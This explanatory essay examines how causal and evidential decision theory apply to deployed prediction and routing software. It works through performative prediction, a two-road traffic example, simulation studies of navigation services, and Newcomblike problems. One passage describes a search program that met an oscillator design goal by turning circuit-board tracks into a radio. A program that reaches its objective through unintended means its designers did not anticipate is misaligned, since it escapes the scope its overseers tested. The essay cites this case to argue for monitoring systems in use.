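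| 1. What is the action, and who sets it? | Logs of the program's output and of what people then did | Replace a few outputs at random and see what changes | The outcome table describes an act that somebody else controls |
| 2. Do the probabilities hold when the program chooses? | Who made the choices in the training records, and what they knew | A randomised trial | An action does worse in the trial than the program predicted |
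| 3. Does anything that the action does not cause respond to the policy? | Who can study the program's code or past choices | Change the policy and compare cases where the action stayed the same | The same action has different results under the two policies |
| 4. Do copies run elsewhere? | The number of installations, their share of the traffic or trade, and any shared random seeds | Run many copies together in a simulation | The best action for one copy is a bad one when every copy takes it |
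| 5. Does the program score actions or policies? | The training objective | Run the program in a simulation that has a known best policy | The program settles on a policy that another fixed policy beats |

An early answer can shorten the check. If a person makes the final choice, the program's only action is to give advice, and the other questions apply to that action. If the program passes the second question and the answers to the third and fourth are no, CDT and EDT will usually agree, as they do in a standard decision network. The fifth question then matters only if the program forgets its earlier steps.

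A trial for the second question would show that the hospital program withheld a useful drug. Nobody who responds to the program should be able to predict the random assignments, as MacDermott and colleagues require.

The second and third questions are easy to confuse. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, discuss a bank that predicts which customers will default on a loan. If the bank charges risky customers more interest, they become more likely to default. This is an effect of the bank's action, which the bank may be able to allow for by predicting defaults at each interest rate. But customers may also change their payment habits to suit the model, which is a response to the bank's policy and harder to correct. Suppose 4% of applicants with a year of punctual payments default, and the bank then announces that everyone with such a record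 will get a loan. If 9% of the next group with that record default, the announcement has made it riskier to give the same loan to a customer with the same file.

The simulations for the last two questions can include only the connections the tester has thought of. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a search program that had to design an oscillator. The program turned the tracks on a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant would not have allowed this solution. A program that passes in simulation therefore still needs monitoring in use.

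### Identical software on two roads

Suppose two roads lead out of a town. Road A takes 20 + 40x minutes, where x is the share of vehicles that use it, and road B always takes 35 minutes. In the records from before anyone had routing software, 10% of vehicles used A, so it took 24 minutes. Every vehicle now runs the same program, which compares 24 minutes with 35 and chooses A. With all the traffic on it, A takes 60 minutes.

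The program sets the route if the vehicles drive themselves, but a navigation app only recommends one. If the app recommended A to everybody, and 37.5% of drivers followed the recommendation while the rest took B, both roads would take 35 minutes.

A small randomised trial would not reveal the problem. If the company sent one vehicle in a thousand down A at random while the others followed the old policy, those vehicles would take 24 minutes, as predicted, because the prediction is correct for one vehicle's choice. The test for the third question would reveal it, because a trip on A takes 24 minutes under the old policy and 60 under the new one. A simulation with many copies would give the same result before the new policy was used on the road.

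The average trip takes x(20 + 40x) + 35(1 − x) = 35 − 15x + 40x² minutes, which is lowest when x is 15/80, or 18.75%:

| Share of vehicles on A | Time on A | Time on B | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (the program's first choice) | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| 37.5% (stable) | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 18.75% (best) | 27.5 | 35 | 33.6 |
| 10% (old habits) | 24 | 35 | 33.9 |
| 0% | 20 | 35 | 35 |

If each vehicle takes A with probability 37.5%, none can save time by switching, so this policy is ratifiable. But it is no better than closing road A and slightly worse than the drivers' old habits. The best policy is to take A with probability 18.75%. Under that policy, a vehicle on B could save 7.5 minutes by moving to A, so a program that scores single actions will abandon it. *Re-routing game* (2024) models the same incentive in a road network where every vehicle receives a jointly optimal route and some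 "greedy" vehicles leave it to reduce their own costs.

The company can remove the incentive to deviate from the best policy by adding a 7.5-minute penalty to A's score. The two roads then score equally when 18.75% of vehicles use A, as the best policy requires, although the program still scores actions.

EDT's advice depends on what the program can choose. If the program must name one road and is certain that every copy will name the same one, EDT scores A at 60 and B at 35, so all the vehicles take B. If the program can choose a probability, and takes its choice as evidence that every copy will choose the same probability, EDT recommends 18.75%.

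Retraining on the latest data does not solve the problem. After a day on which everybody takes A, the program estimates that A takes 60 minutes and sends everybody to B. A few test vehicles then record 20 minutes on the empty road, so the program sends everybody back to A. Trips average 47.5 minutes. Retraining on all past data does only a little better. The program then sends everybody to A whenever A's average time so far is below 35 minutes, which happens on 37.5% of days in the long run. Both roads average 35 minutes in the records, but the average trip takes 0.375 × 60 + 0.625 × 35 = 44.4 minutes, because A is slow on the days when the vehicles use it.

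How serious this is depends on how many vehicles run the program. If they make up a share s of the traffic and other drivers don't change their habits, sending them all down A makes that road take 24 + 36s minutes. A remains faster than B until s reaches about 31%. When s is below about 14%, sending them all down A is also the best policy for the company's vehicles as a group.

### Navigation services in real cities

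In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They requested routes from Google Maps, TomTom and other services, then varied the share of vehicles that followed these routes from 0% to 100%. When all vehicles followed them, the traffic used up to 14% fewer road segments than when none did.

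In heavy traffic, the effect on carbon dioxide emissions varied by city. In Rome, the services reduced emissions most at adoption rates between 20% and 70%. Past some adoption rate, four of the six services raised emissions above the level with no adoption, including Bing Maps by 9.1% and TomTom's fastest-route setting by 0.5%. But in Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services still cut emissions by 19–22% at full adoption. TomTom's eco-routing setting, which takes fuel use into account, followed a similar pattern to the others, so choosing an efficient route for each trip does not guarantee lower emissions across the city.

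In the simulations, routes from competing navigation services overlapped by 76% on average, so a tester who counts only the copies of one product can underestimate how many programs choose alike. Vehicles that followed the services shared the roads with vehicles that ignored them, so comparing the two groups within one city would understate the software's effect. Comparing whole cities, as in the test for self-driving cars, avoids this problem. The simulations used typical traffic conditions and did not let the services respond to the jams they caused. Cornacchia and colleagues think this probably makes their estimates too low, though a service that learned to spread traffic out could have the opposite effect.

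### Stable models and best models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out a general theory of such feedback. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome that it forecasts. D(θ) stands for the data that arise when somebody uses a model with settings θ, and the theory distinguishes two goals:

- A model is *performatively stable* if no other model has a lower error on the data that the first model causes. Retraining on these data gives the same model back.
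- A model is *performatively optimal* if its error on the data it causes is at least as low as every other model's error on the data that the *other* model causes.

If travel time takes the place of error, the stable policy in the routing example is 37.5% and the optimal one 18.75%.

The two goals can differ even if the model does nothing except forecast. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. To put numbers on their example, say that the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% raises the chance of heads to 74%. Retraining changes the forecast to 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually to 75%, where it is correct:

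| | Forecast | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast is inaccurate, but it makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the average error. A bank could likewise lower its prediction error by making risky customers more certain to default. "Optimal" means only that the model minimizes the measure the designer chose, so the designer has to choose a measure worth minimizing.

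Perdomo and colleagues describe D(θ) as the result of a do-intervention on the model's settings. The optimal model is therefore the one CDT recommends if the choice is of a whole policy. The stable model is more like a ratifiable choice.

Stability is much easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that checking stability requires data from only one model, whereas checking optimality requires a comparison with what every other model would have caused. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) calls optimality "inherently a counterfactual statement". According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), a stable model is one whose own data cannot show that another model would be better. An operator whose trips all take 35 minutes would therefore have to try another policy to find any fault in the stable one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives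 a much worse case, in which methods for finding stable models lead to the model with the *highest* error on the data it causes.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable model if the error measure is suitably curved and people respond weakly and smoothly to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, stable models are also close to optimal ones. But many organisations act only when a prediction crosses a threshold, so the response may not be smooth. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites public schools in Wisconsin, where pupils just below a cutoff for extra help were much more likely to graduate than pupils just above it.

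In an extreme version of this problem, no single forecast is stable. Suppose a school makes the same forecast for every pupil and helps them all if their predicted chance of graduating is 50% or less. Everybody graduates with help, and nobody does without it. If the forecast is 0%, everybody gets help and graduates, so retraining changes the forecast to 100%. Nobody then gets help or graduates, and retraining changes the forecast back to 0%.

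Farina and Perdomo propose choosing at random among several models. If the school retrains on *all* its past data, its forecasts are 0%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60% and so on, getting closer to 50%. A random choice among the forecasts so far becomes nearly stable, because no fixed forecast would have had a much lower error on the same data.

They prove that this works however people respond, as long as the learning method does nearly as well over time as the best fixed model in hindsight. Retraining on all past data meets this condition for the school's squared errors, but not for the two roads, where all the vehicles kept switching routes together. Changing the probability of A in small steps would meet the condition there.

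Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduce the number of models an organisation has to try. For a model with d adjustable settings and a tolerance of ε, their method needs roughly d × log(1/ε) models. With 10 settings and a tolerance of 0.001, that is about 70, ignoring constants and smaller factors, while the general guarantee in their other paper would require about a million.

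They note that a large social media platform may be able to introduce a new model only a few dozen times a year, so introducing even 70 could take more than a year. The number of models needed grows with the number of settings, which makes the method impractical for a neural network with millions of settings. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case when the tolerance is very small. Both papers guarantee stability but not a good result, so trips in the two-road example would still take 35 minutes.

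### How much the label matters

In the routing example, using outdated data lengthens trips far more than using CDT instead of EDT. The program's first choice leads to 60-minute trips because it relies on travel times from before the software existed. A CDT program that correctly predicted what the other vehicles would do would reduce this to 35 minutes. An EDT program that chose a shared probability would save another 1.4 minutes.

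In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Nate Soares argues that such situations are common because people constantly reveal how they make decisions, through their expressions, habits and reputations, and others act on this information. The information only has to correlate with the eventual choice. When Soares worked at Google, he pitched the same project differently to each team leader, depending on what he thought would persuade them. In his view, this put the team leaders in a Newcomblike problem.

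He gives the example of a job interview. A candidate who looks confident gets a job worth $100,000 whether they then act boldly or timidly. A candidate who looks shy gets nothing for acting timidly and loses $10 for acting boldly, because the interviewer laughs at them. People who are going to act boldly tend to look confident beforehand. Once the interview starts, CDT recommends acting timidly, which saves $10 if the candidate looked shy and otherwise makes no difference. If a candidate's appearance matches their later behavior with probability m, and they don't know how they look, EDT scores the two options as follows:

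EDT, bold: 100,000m − 10(1 − m)

EDT, timid: 100,000(1 − m)

Boldness is better if m is above 50.0025%, so a very weak correlation is enough to make the theories disagree.

Soares concedes that in many of these situations, what others know does not change the payoffs enough to matter, and that people usually do well in the rest because they care about honor and reputation. He also concedes that a CDT agent that expected the interview would commit itself to boldness in advance. He gives examples but no count, so the essay supports the claim that Newcomblike problems are common better than the claim that they are the norm. He writes about people and leaves AI to a later post.

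MacDermott and colleagues give a reason to expect AI systems to face more such problems, which is that others can copy or inspect a program's code. This matters for vehicle fleets and for trading programs whose rivals study them, but much less for a program that looks for tumors in X-rays, because a tumor does not respond to the program's policy.

Others think the theories rarely disagree. Yudkowsky, in *Newcomblike decision problems*, contrasts Newcomblike problems with more "normal" ones, where the theories give the same answer, and suggests that voting may be the most realistic Newcomblike case. *Real-Life Newcomb Problems*, the abstract of a philosophy talk, argues that realistic cases are rare and that we can often deal with them by changing other parts of the problem description. The 7.5-minute charge is a change of this kind, because it gives the operator the best policy without requiring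 a different decision theory.

A designer can also decide which algorithm to build without settling which theory is rational. Philosophers usually propose CDT and EDT as standards for judging a choice, not as designs for software. Installing routing software *causes* every vehicle to follow its policy, so a designer who accepts CDT has the same reason to install the 18.75% policy as one who accepts EDT. The two designers might disagree if somebody had already predicted which software they would install and acted on the prediction.

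Soares and Fallenstein, who criticize CDT, write that treating an action as a separate node in a causal graph "may be a fine computational expedient for practical decision making", though they doubt that it always identifies the best action. Their research agenda is about systems smarter than humans, for which they consider even extensive testing inadequate unless developers also understand why the system should work outside the tests.

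Rob Bensinger, who worked with them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sees the strange advice that both CDT and EDT give in some cases as a sign that researchers misunderstand something basic about decision-making. He has said that the main worry was never that developers would build CDT into AI systems by mistake. Clearing up the misunderstanding might help researchers understand advanced AI, but a company doesn't need to do that first to stop its vehicles from all taking road A.
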